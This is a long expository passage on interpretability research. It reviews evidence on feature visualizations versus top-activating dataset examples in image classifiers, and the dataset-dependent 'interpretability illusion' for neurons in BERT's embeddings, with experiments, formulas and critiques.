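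The quiz also has a shortcut. Participants can evidently rule out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) exposed this by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the exact middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two widely used image classifiers.

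Some of the 82% may therefore come from knowing what a unit does not respond to. The size of this effect differs between networks, and Colin and colleagues didn't measure it for InceptionV1, so its contribution to the 82% is unknown. It probably doesn't explain why photographs did better, because they also did better when participants saw only strongly activating references.

### Covering part of the picture

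*Feature Visualization* also makes the original argument for synthetic images, which was that they leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause of a unit's response. If a unit responds only to eyes, its top photographs may all show dogs' faces, but a synthetic image should show just the eyes. Picking between two whole photographs doesn't test whether the synthetic image isolates the eyes, because the right answer contains both the eyes and the face.

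Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test of causal understanding for their 2021 paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. A computer tried every position for the patch and selected the two that left the activation highest and lowest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

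Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different references. One group saw nine synthetic images, another saw nine of the photographs that most activated the unit, and a third saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the patch that most affected the unit's activation, and the last group saw no references.

The group with synthetic images was right 68% of the time (the paper's results section gives 67%). The group with no references was right 60% of the time, and the groups with other aids scored between 66% and 67%.

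People can score 60% without any information about the unit because they can make sensible guesses. For example, covering the main object in a picture probably matters more than covering a patch of sky. The researchers tested such rules and found that always keeping the main object visible gives 63%, as does always covering the patch with less contrast. Synthetic images produced about one more correct answer in every twelve questions than no references did, and they beat these rules, which ignore the unit altogether, by only five points.

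The difference between synthetic images and the other aids is even smaller, at one or two points, and well within the margin of error of three or four points. If photographs mislead people about causes and synthetic images don't, the synthetic group should have done clearly better, but it didn't. Combining the two kinds of image didn't help either, although researchers commonly look at them together.

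Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the paper's two first authors took the test themselves and scored 69% with synthetic images, 73% with photographs and 62% with no references. Scores were low partly because many questions were very hard. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects on the unit, but in some pairs the effects were nearly equal. For most units, accuracy was close to chance or just above it, though a few units were much easier, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. A fixed square is also a crude way to remove a cause such as an eye, because it may cover only half of the eye or also cover the nose.

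The result is therefore weak evidence about whether synthetic images contain causal information. It is better evidence that people don't get more of that information from nine synthetic images than from nine photographs, which is more relevant to someone reading a paper.

### Other networks and weaker activations

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had developed most of their visualization techniques. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph quiz on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For the main comparison, the team drew 84 units at random from each network, choosing a layer first and then a unit within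 it. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

The experiment did not find cleaner units in larger networks, even though a larger network has more units and so less need to store several properties in each. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the networks, and slightly lower for the newest ones than for InceptionV1. Accuracy was higher with photographs than with synthetic images on every network where the team compared the two. The team made no synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted method. Synthetic images were noticeably more helpful for a network trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input than for the others, but even there photographs helped far more.

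Accuracy fell when the researchers made the quiz slightly harder, which is the most important result for anyone who relies on top examples. Previously, the strongly activating photograph in each question had come from the extreme top of the dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers instead took it from the 99th percentile, and later from the 95th and the 85th, while the references stayed at the extreme top. Accuracy with photographic references dropped sharply at the first step, and accuracy with synthetic references fell close to chance.

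An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset. Yet at this level, people who had just seen nine of the unit's strongest images could often no longer recognize what it was responding to. Units with high scores on the easy quiz could still drop sharply, so clear top examples are a poor guide to which units will stay clear at lower activations.

The harder questions may have been unfair if the strongest images belong to a separate group that the unit responds to differently. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the number of images tapers off smoothly as activation rises, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a separate group less likely, but it doesn't show that the unit responds to only one thing, since responses to several things can combine into one smooth curve. The unit may also respond to the same thing throughout, but that thing may be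 harder to see in images that activate it less. Either way, people had not learned enough from the top images to recognize what the unit responds to in the weaker ones.

### Replacing the viewers with a formula

Human answers are expensive, so the group looked for a substitute. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program take the quiz. It uses an existing model of how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph $q$ and the images in a set $E$. The program first computes how much more each photograph resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

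$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the right answer and $q^-$ the wrong one, the program's probability of answering correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 questions. The team set $\alpha$, the only adjustable number, using 5% of the units for which they had human answers.

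The scores closely match human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 across units and 0.98 across networks. Noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82 across units. The researchers also used the program to find the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest among the untested units in each of two networks. They then tested these units, along with randomly chosen ones, on 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores, worst on those with low scores, and in between on the random ones.

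The team could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6. Much of the difference between networks came from how many very unclear units they contained, since the best units scored about equally well in every network. An early trial found no systematic difference between a network's original units and SAE features.

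InceptionV1 was the easiest to interpret of all 835 networks by this measure. *Feature Visualization*, *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* all drew their examples from it, so many of the best-known pictures in the field come from the top-ranked network. Choosing a network is a kind of selection, even if nobody chose InceptionV1 for its interpretability, and a random sample of its units can't correct for that.

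The automated score has the same limitations as the quiz it is modeled on. It is high when a unit's top photographs look alike and differ from its bottom ones, and the standard version leaves out the images in between. The shortcut that Colin and colleagues found probably also raises the score, since the formula directly includes resemblance to the weakly activating references. Human accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but Colin and colleagues calculate that ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Measuring against the baseline reverses the order of the two networks, so small differences in such rankings are not very reliable.

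*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes another automated approach. It computes how clear a unit's example images are and whether they suggest several meanings, and checks these measures against human judgments. It finds large differences between networks. The less interpretable ones usually include vision transformers, but also smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. This doesn't fit neatly with the finding that clarity tends to fall as accuracy rises, but the two approaches use "interpretable" for different measures and test different sets of networks.

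Colin and colleagues later replaced the quiz with two tasks that don't involve ruling out a wrong photograph. They studied SAE features from six vision transformers and showed participants a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature fires in each photograph. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature would fire. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

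The clicking score runs from 0 to 100, and a click on a spot with average activation scores 50. The median was 86 for a medium-sized network trained on labeled images. Four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Again, performance on standard vision tasks did not predict the scores. Features that fire in a small, well-defined area were easier to understand, but with only six networks, this pattern could have other causes.

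DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, received the highest confidence ratings for its descriptions, but it had the lowest clicking score and people agreed least about what its features meant. This is worrying for anyone who judges a feature by looking at a page of examples, because they have only their feeling of having understood it to go on. However, the researchers picked the features that mattered most to the networks' predictions on a fixed set of images, rather than a random sample. Because everybody saw the synthetic image together with the photographs and heatmaps, the study also can't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

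### Following an image through the network

People might do badly with synthetic images because they are bad at interpreting them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, therefore looked for a test that needs no viewers. They show that someone who controls a model can make its feature visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary images. Most networks have no such adversary, so the more practical concern is whether a normal network's visualizations can also mislead.

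One check uses the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit's meaning is known because training assigned it one category, such as cats. A good visualization of the cat unit should contain features such as paws and whiskers. When the network processes it, the units in earlier layers that respond to those features should become active, as they do for photographs of cats. If the visualization activates the cat unit through different earlier units, it can't explain how the network recognizes cats in photographs.

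The researchers recorded the activations of each layer and computed three correlations: between two photographs from the same category ($r_{\text{same}}$), between photographs from different categories ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and between photographs from a category and the visualization of that category's unit ($r_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the third on a scale set by the other two:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

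A value of 1 means the layer responds to the cat visualization as it would to another cat photograph. A value of 0 means the visualization is no more similar to a cat photograph, measured by this layer's responses, than a photograph of an airplane or a pizza is.

The similarity was near 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

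A low value in the earliest layers is not very surprising, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in its fine detail. They are concerned about the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects. If those layers don't respond to a cat visualization as they do to cat photographs, something is wrong with the usual explanation that the visualization shows the parts the network assembles into a cat.

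They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images, meaning that a visualization shows one way to excite a unit and photographs mostly excite it in another. The evidence is good, but it covers one network, one visualization method and units in the final layer. The measure also compares whole layers, so a visualization could activate the few units that matter for cats and still score badly because the other units respond differently. And the visualizations must have some connection to natural images, or the participants in the first quiz couldn't have reached 82%.

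### What a maximum can predict

Better visualization methods might pass this check. Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about whether any image that maximally activates a unit can reliably show how the unit behaves on other inputs.

Suppose a unit computes a function $f$ that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A viewer uses this information and any rule $D$ to make a prediction $D(x)$ of $f(x)$ for every other image $x$.

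There is always a lazy rule, which is to predict the halfway point between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image. Its error is never more than half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same general type that has exactly the same visualization and for which

$$\sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

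(The left side is the largest error over all images.) This holds whether the viewer knows nothing about the function, knows that it is a neural network, or even knows that the network was trained in the standard way to fit data. By a second theorem, the viewer is also not guaranteed to succeed at the easier task of saying whether the activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

A simple example shows why. Suppose images have just two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes $0.9a + 0.1b$ and another computes $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both are most active when both pixels are 1 and least active when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The visualizations show the direction of each pixel's effect but not its size, even though these units are far simpler than any in a real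 network.

Geirhos and colleagues find that visualizations are guaranteed to help viewers predict a unit's activation only under strong assumptions, which a typical unit in an image classifier doesn't meet. A visualization is enough if the activation never changes or varies linearly with a single number. A viewer who knows that the activation can change only slowly between similar images can at least tell high activations from low ones.

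The theorem shows that another unit with the same picture could behave very differently, but not that training often produces such a unit. Finding out how often predictions fail in practice requires experiments like the ones with human viewers, who did better than chance on the easiest questions and much worse on slightly harder ones. The argument also applies to top-activating photographs, which likewise describe a function only near its highest values and leave at least as much open about the rest as a synthetic image does.

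### The case for synthetic images

None of the researchers behind these experiments wants to abandon feature visualization. The web page for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* says the method has an important place in the field, and thanks Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, and others for comments that prompted the study. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other methods, including photographs from the dataset.

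Defenders of synthetic images can accept most of this criticism. In their view, a synthetic image suggests what a unit might detect, and the researcher then tests that idea by other means. The ideas only need to be right often enough to justify the time spent checking them, and by that standard synthetic images did rather well in the first quiz. The participants had a few seconds with each unit and couldn't follow up on their guesses, whereas a researcher may spend days on one neuron.

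The argument about causes also holds in a weaker form. When things often appear together in photographs, it is hard to tell which of them activates a neuron. The top photographs for a curve detector, for example, were full of clocks. Synthetic images can suggest an alternative explanation that the photographs hide, and they helped to establish that the neuron for cats and cars responds separately to each.

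The experiments undermine the assumption that synthetic images are generally better at this. People who saw photographs did better in one task and equally well in the other, and collecting photographs requires no tuning. Synthetic images have sometimes corrected a misleading set of photographs, but researchers chose those cases for display. None of these experiments compared how often this happens with how often photographs correct a synthetic image. If the image's role is to suggest a hypothesis, a paper that prints it without the follow-up tests gives readers no evidence for that hypothesis.

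### Sampling many images for one unit

Some of the trouble comes from looking only at the maximum, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose an end to this practice in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that the image with the highest possible activation may be very unlike the images that typically activate the unit, and that its appearance also depends on the constraints researchers add to make it look natural. They also object to the usual pages of dataset photographs. Because a dataset is finite, the same few extreme photographs keep turning up. If a researcher instead takes every photograph above some activation threshold, most will often be ones that barely pass it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and change what the unit seems to represent.

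Their alternative is to describe a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let $p(x)$ be how common an image $x$ is among natural images, and let $s(x)$ be the unit's activation on it. The new distribution makes each image more common according to how strongly it activates the unit:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this preference, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

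Suppose 90% of images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give it 2, and 1% give it 5. With $\beta = 1$, the three groups make up about 30%, 22% and 49% of the new distribution. The strongest images are now the most common, but a dozen samples will probably include a few from the middle group, which a page of top examples would leave out. With $\beta = 2$, the strongest group makes up 97%, and the samples would look much like an ordinary page of top examples. An author using this method still chooses which activations to display, but can state that choice as a number and vary it.

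Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, they nudge the image in the direction that increases the unit's activation. They tested the method on units that an SAE variant extracted from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. For each of 100 units, drawn at random from those with high activations, raters saw four images from each of three methods without knowing which method had made them. The raters described what the images had in common and scored how clear the common element was from 1 to 4.

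Four human raters gave the new method an average score of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for a recent version of the traditional optimization approach and 1.95 for a method that searches for text prompts to give an image generator. Two AI models used as additional raters also preferred the new method. The raters' descriptions agreed with one another slightly more for the new method.

A gain of a full point on a four-point scale is large, and the random draw makes it more convincing than a hand-picked gallery would be. But the raters judged only whether the images seemed to share a clear concept. They did not have to predict how the unit would respond to new inputs, a task on which synthetic images had failed before, and Colin and colleagues found that people can feel confident about features they have misunderstood. The generator could add to this problem, since its images may seem meaningful partly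 because it has learned to produce natural-looking pictures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it could also miss patterns that affect the model but never occur in natural images.

They also adjusted all three methods to reach about the same activation as each unit's top four photographs, so the images in the rating study represent the strong end of the range, much as a conventional page does. The raters scored only generated images, not the photographs, which had outperformed synthetic images on every network in the earlier experiments that compared the two.

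## Neuron 221 in BERT and its three meanings

Zhou and colleagues complain that a finite dataset keeps supplying the same few extreme photographs. Text datasets have a similar problem. In 2021, seven researchers at Google found that when they switched from one text dataset to another, a neuron's top examples changed completely, and so did the meaning those examples suggested.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and their colleagues examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Google had trained BERT to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps that way of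 phrasing a question. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, people took a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* because the top examples show a consistent pattern, but the pattern depends on the dataset. Someone who saw only one of the three lists would have little reason to doubt the pattern in it.

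It is harder to show that no single description fits all three lists. For example, all nine sentences that the paper prints for neuron 221 contain a proper name, so a reader could call it a name detector. But names are common in Wikipedia and in novels, and this description would again rely on finding a pattern in a few selected sentences, which is how the neuron was given three different meanings.

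### A blind test with random sentences

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia more generally, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT places a special classification token at the start of every input, and researchers often use the token's 768 final-layer activations as an embedding that summarizes the whole sentence. Each position in the embedding is a neuron.

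The team picked neurons at random and found the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues had done with images, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then looked in each set for a pattern, which could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or sentence length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were chosen for high activation or drawn at random.

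| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random sentences. So top-activating sentences have more in common than random ones, but equally so for neurons and random directions.

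Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Rough 95% intervals based on the counts are 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore well supported. The paper's claim that the illusion is "equally pervasive" among neurons and random directions is less well supported, since a true difference of up to about 20 points either way would fit the data. Even if neurons were somewhat better, top examples would still be weak evidence, because those for a random direction would usually look meaningful too.

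The effect also varied between corpora. On the two Wikipedia corpora, both annotators found a pattern in 29 of the 31 top-activating sets. On novels, they both found one in only 5 of 12 top-activating sets, compared with 1 of 6 random sets.

The team also counted distinct patterns across the four corpora, merging descriptions that meant the same thing, and found an average of 2.5 per neuron. This is the main evidence that other neurons behave like neuron 221, but the paper does not document it well. The table's 25 neuron sets are spread over the four corpora. If each set belonged to a different neuron, annotators would have seen each neuron on only one corpus, so the average must come from fewer than 25 neurons or from sets outside the table. Annotators could also find several patterns in one set, so some of the 2.5 may reflect variety within a corpus.

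### Why almost any direction produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources, starting with the corpora. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the sentences formed a separate cluster for each corpus. A linear classifier could also identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the neuron is the first of them. On Quora, questions about songs lie near (3, 8) and questions about jobs near (1, 9). On Wikipedia, dated events lie near (3, −8) and census figures near (1, −7). The neuron's top examples are then songs on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia, both with an activation of 3. But the two groups are 16 units apart and share only that first number.

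If we replace the neuron with an arbitrary direction, (−0.6, 0.8), songs score 4.6 and jobs 6.6, so the top Quora examples are about jobs. Dated events score −8.2 and census figures −6.2, so the top Wikipedia examples are about the census. The arbitrary direction also gives two coherent lists, although neither topic has any special connection with it.

The top groups from the two corpora have equal activations in the example, but in BERT they often don't. For every neuron and pair of corpora, the team compared the activation ranges of the two top tens, which overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other. A researcher who pooled those two corpora would see top examples from only one of them and wouldn't learn that the other's suggested a different meaning.

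Separate corpora explain why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. The paper's second explanation is that sentences near each other in BERT's embedding space tend to be similar. If the sentence furthest in some direction belongs to a cluster of similar sentences, the rest of the cluster will often be among the top-activating examples too.

The team tested this with a *locality score*. For each top-activating sentence, they found the ten nearest sentences in the full embedding space and recorded how close they were, measured by the dot product. They also recorded how close the top-activating sentences were to one another. If the top ten are simply a neighborhood, the two sets of values should have similar histograms. Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the heights of bar $b$ in the two histograms. The score is their overlap,

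$$\text{locality} = \frac{\sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)}{\sum_b \max(p_b, q_b)}.$$

It is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

The average score was 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for those they had found meaningless, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. The difference supports local geometry as one cause, but scores this close to 0 are weak evidence that it is the main one. It is also unclear which directions counted as meaningless. There were only three sets in which both annotators found no pattern, all for neurons rather than random directions, and none from the Wikipedia corpora. Yet the paper reports scores for meaningless directions on all four corpora, so it must have used a looser definition for those scores.

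Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and one about songs like a Noel Gallagher track is in the top ten for 40. The 1% of Quora questions that lie furthest from the rest fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. The songs at the top of neuron 221's list are therefore less informative, because questions that quote lyrics or titles also rank highly for many other neurons. The illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 1% of questions and then the most distant 10%, so outliers don't fully explain it.

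The third source is the annotators. One of them noted 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another noted 23 in 40. Some of this difference may come from which sets each person received, but annotators also saw patterns in random sentences. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern, and a third of the individual verdicts on random sentences were positive. A researcher who reads a page of top examples without a second opinion or a random page for comparison could be misled in the same way.

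### Concepts that hold in one corpus or in all of them

Directions in BERT's embedding space may still be meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the space could represent a concept. A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences with the concept become steadily more common, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level concept* has such a direction only within the region where one corpus lies. A *local concept* is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics, for example, might lie close together without becoming steadily more common in any direction.

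To look for global and dataset-level concepts, the team used the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into fifths, and counted how often a given token appeared in each fifth. They then checked whether the count rose at every step or fell at every step. The word "quick" becomes steadily rarer in Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 increases. Five different counts can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two are steadily rising or falling, so chance would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time.

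The team ran this test on 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs had a steady trend. In 1.6% of pairs, the count rose steadily in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four. If the trends in different corpora were unrelated, this would happen in only about 0.06% of pairs, so the result is good evidence that some directions are global. But only about 6% of the trends visible in one corpus hold in the same direction in all four.

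The tokens with steady trends for the most neurons were the quotation mark, with 125 neurons, and common words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was". This test favors frequent tokens because their counts are less noisy. Still, these global directions seem to reflect grammar and style more than topics such as songs or military history.

An annotator reading only the top ten sentences could easily miss a global concept. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top ten may share something else that is more noticeable, which can suggest a concept that the direction doesn't track. And if a direction combines ten global concepts, the top ten might contain one sentence for each, leaving the annotator with no visible pattern.

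### How far the result depends on the embedding

The classification token was a questionable choice if the aim was to study meaning. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), Reimers and Gurevych had tested how well the similarity between two sentences' embeddings matched labels for how closely related the sentences were. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the untuned classification token had an average correlation of 29, and averaging BERT's output over all the tokens gave 55. Both did worse than averaging GloVe vectors, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of alternatives, but they defend the classification token as the choice in the original BERT paper and the default in widely used software, and note that it produced coherent clusters. They also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too.

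Later work on the same token narrows the result further. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) studied 6,507 sentences with a slightly different version of BERT, taking the classification token's output after one additional layer. They found that the neurons there were "extremely intercorrelated". A single direction accounted for more than half of the variation between sentences, and three together accounted for 76%.

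When Nikolaev and Padó read the sentences at the extremes of the five main directions, they found groups such as bare headings, short conversational replies and brief quoted lines. Several of the directions were correlated with sentence length. They found little evidence of principled semantic properties and suggest that the token mostly tracks the kinds of sentences that tend to follow one another, which is useful for one of BERT's training tasks. (They read only the extremes, and acknowledge that activations in the middle may encode other groups.)

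If the same holds for the embeddings in the 2021 study, the 25 neurons amount to far fewer than 25 independent cases. Neurons and random directions would both pick up the same few dominant directions, which would help explain why they did equally well. The result may then not extend to networks where activations vary in many more ways.

Neurons and random directions might also be alike here because the final-layer embedding is part of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model like BERT reads from and adds to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why individual positions in this list should have no special meaning. Every layer reads and writes the stream through a matrix of learned weights, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to compensate, and get a model with the same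 outputs but different neurons. This means that, in theory, neuron 221 is itself an arbitrary direction.

In practice, the positions aren't quite interchangeable. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values, and that a random rotation made the overall distribution of values look ordinary. They suspected the cause was Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the updates for each parameter separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, later supported this by reporting that the special positions disappeared when a small model was trained with a simpler algorithm. But a position with extreme values need not stand for a concept, so this gives little reason to expect neuron 221 to have a clear meaning.

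Neurons inside a layer are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so a rotation would change what the network computes. Bau and colleagues found such neurons in AlexNet much more interpretable than random directions. The BERT result therefore shows that top examples may fail to distinguish neurons from random directions, but not that neurons in general are no better.

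### Checking a description on other text

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their experiments on several datasets. The simplest way is to rank the sentences of each corpus separately and check whether the description from one corpus fits the top examples from the others. If it doesn't fit, it can be ruled out as a general account of the unit, but a fit is weaker evidence because the corpora may share the same gaps. Shi and colleagues note that whether the model uses the direction at all is a separate causal question.

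Researchers have mostly cited the finding or built on it, without rerunning the blind annotation. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its neurons may escape the illusion because each promotes one particular next token and so should behave more consistently across contexts. It also takes its prompts from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and the top prompts for each neuron it examined came from at least two of them. This check is sensible but less strict than ranking each dataset separately, because a dataset whose sentences activate the neuron less strongly may contribute nothing to the pooled list. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came only from certain contexts.

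Missing examples remain a problem for newer tools. *From Input to Output* (2026) studies SAE features using examples from Neuronpedia, a website that displays text that activates each feature. It also places candidate tokens in short, fixed templates and measures the activations. For one feature, this revealed a pattern of words for location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew that the available Neuronpedia examples didn't show. Another feature responded strongly to the programming keyword "endforeach", which was also absent from its examples. These are individual cases, and the missing tokens may well occur somewhere in the underlying corpus, but a person or program describing a feature from the displayed examples can't see them.

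A description can also be too broad, and trying more corpora won't necessarily reveal this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats. "Animal" correctly describes every image that activates the neuron, so the description gets a perfect score if only those images are checked. But it also covers bears and flamingos, which don't activate the neuron. Some patterns in the BERT study are similarly broad, including "geography", "numbers and dates" and "science". They would probably fit plenty of Wikipedia sentences that hardly activate the neuron, and the team didn't check each pattern against such sentences.

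The term "interpretability illusion" has since spread to other methods. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) applies it to activation patching, in which researchers copy some of a network's activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. The paper shows that patching along an arbitrarily chosen set of directions can also mislead, so even causal experiments need controls.

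### Writing text for a neuron

If every corpus covers only a narrow slice of language, one alternative is to synthesize text that activates a neuron, much as feature visualization synthesizes an image. This is difficult because an optimizer can't change text gradually. It can turn a green pixel red in small steps, but there are no intermediate steps between the words "green" and "red".

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, got around this problem in a model that combined language and vision. They optimized a weighted mixture of words and used the Gumbel softmax to push the mixture towards single words. This produced short phrases that activated the neurons more strongly than those found by a simple corpus search.

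Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried the same approach on BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, and it worked poorly. They started from one of a neuron's top ten corpus sentences, so the optimizer only had to improve on it. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish, but often the method couldn't even get back to its starting point. In one failure, "hands" was the best word for the neuron, but its weight in the mixture was so low that the optimizer discarded it. In another, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to words with similar embeddings, so gradual changes gave the optimizer little guidance.

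*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) looks for inputs that strongly activate a neuron, without requiring them to be words. Its method, *feature textualization*, starts with a random mixture of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary items, repeatedly adjusts it to increase the neuron's activation, and then compares the resulting vector with the vectors of real words. The team applied it to 924 neurons, a random 10% from each of the 12 layers.

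The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, averaged 1.28, or about 3% as much. The optimized vectors also didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, was 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

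Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single neurons in BERT don't encode words. But the optimized vectors lie in a part of the space that words don't occupy, so BERT never receives such inputs when it processes text. As with unconstrained feature visualizations, a neuron's response to them may reveal little about what the neuron does normally. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They also used only one-word inputs, which leaves out phrases and context.

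The method did better with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the team found the neurons it activated most and optimized a vector for the whole group. With 250 neurons, ranked by how close the word brought each one to its maximum, the word nearest to the optimized vector was the original word 67% of the time, but with ten neurons it almost never was. As the researchers say, the test is somewhat circular because they used each word to select its neurons, but it shows that the method can recover a word from a large enough group of the neurons it activates. It also suggests that reading BERT one neuron at a time is the wrong way to find words.

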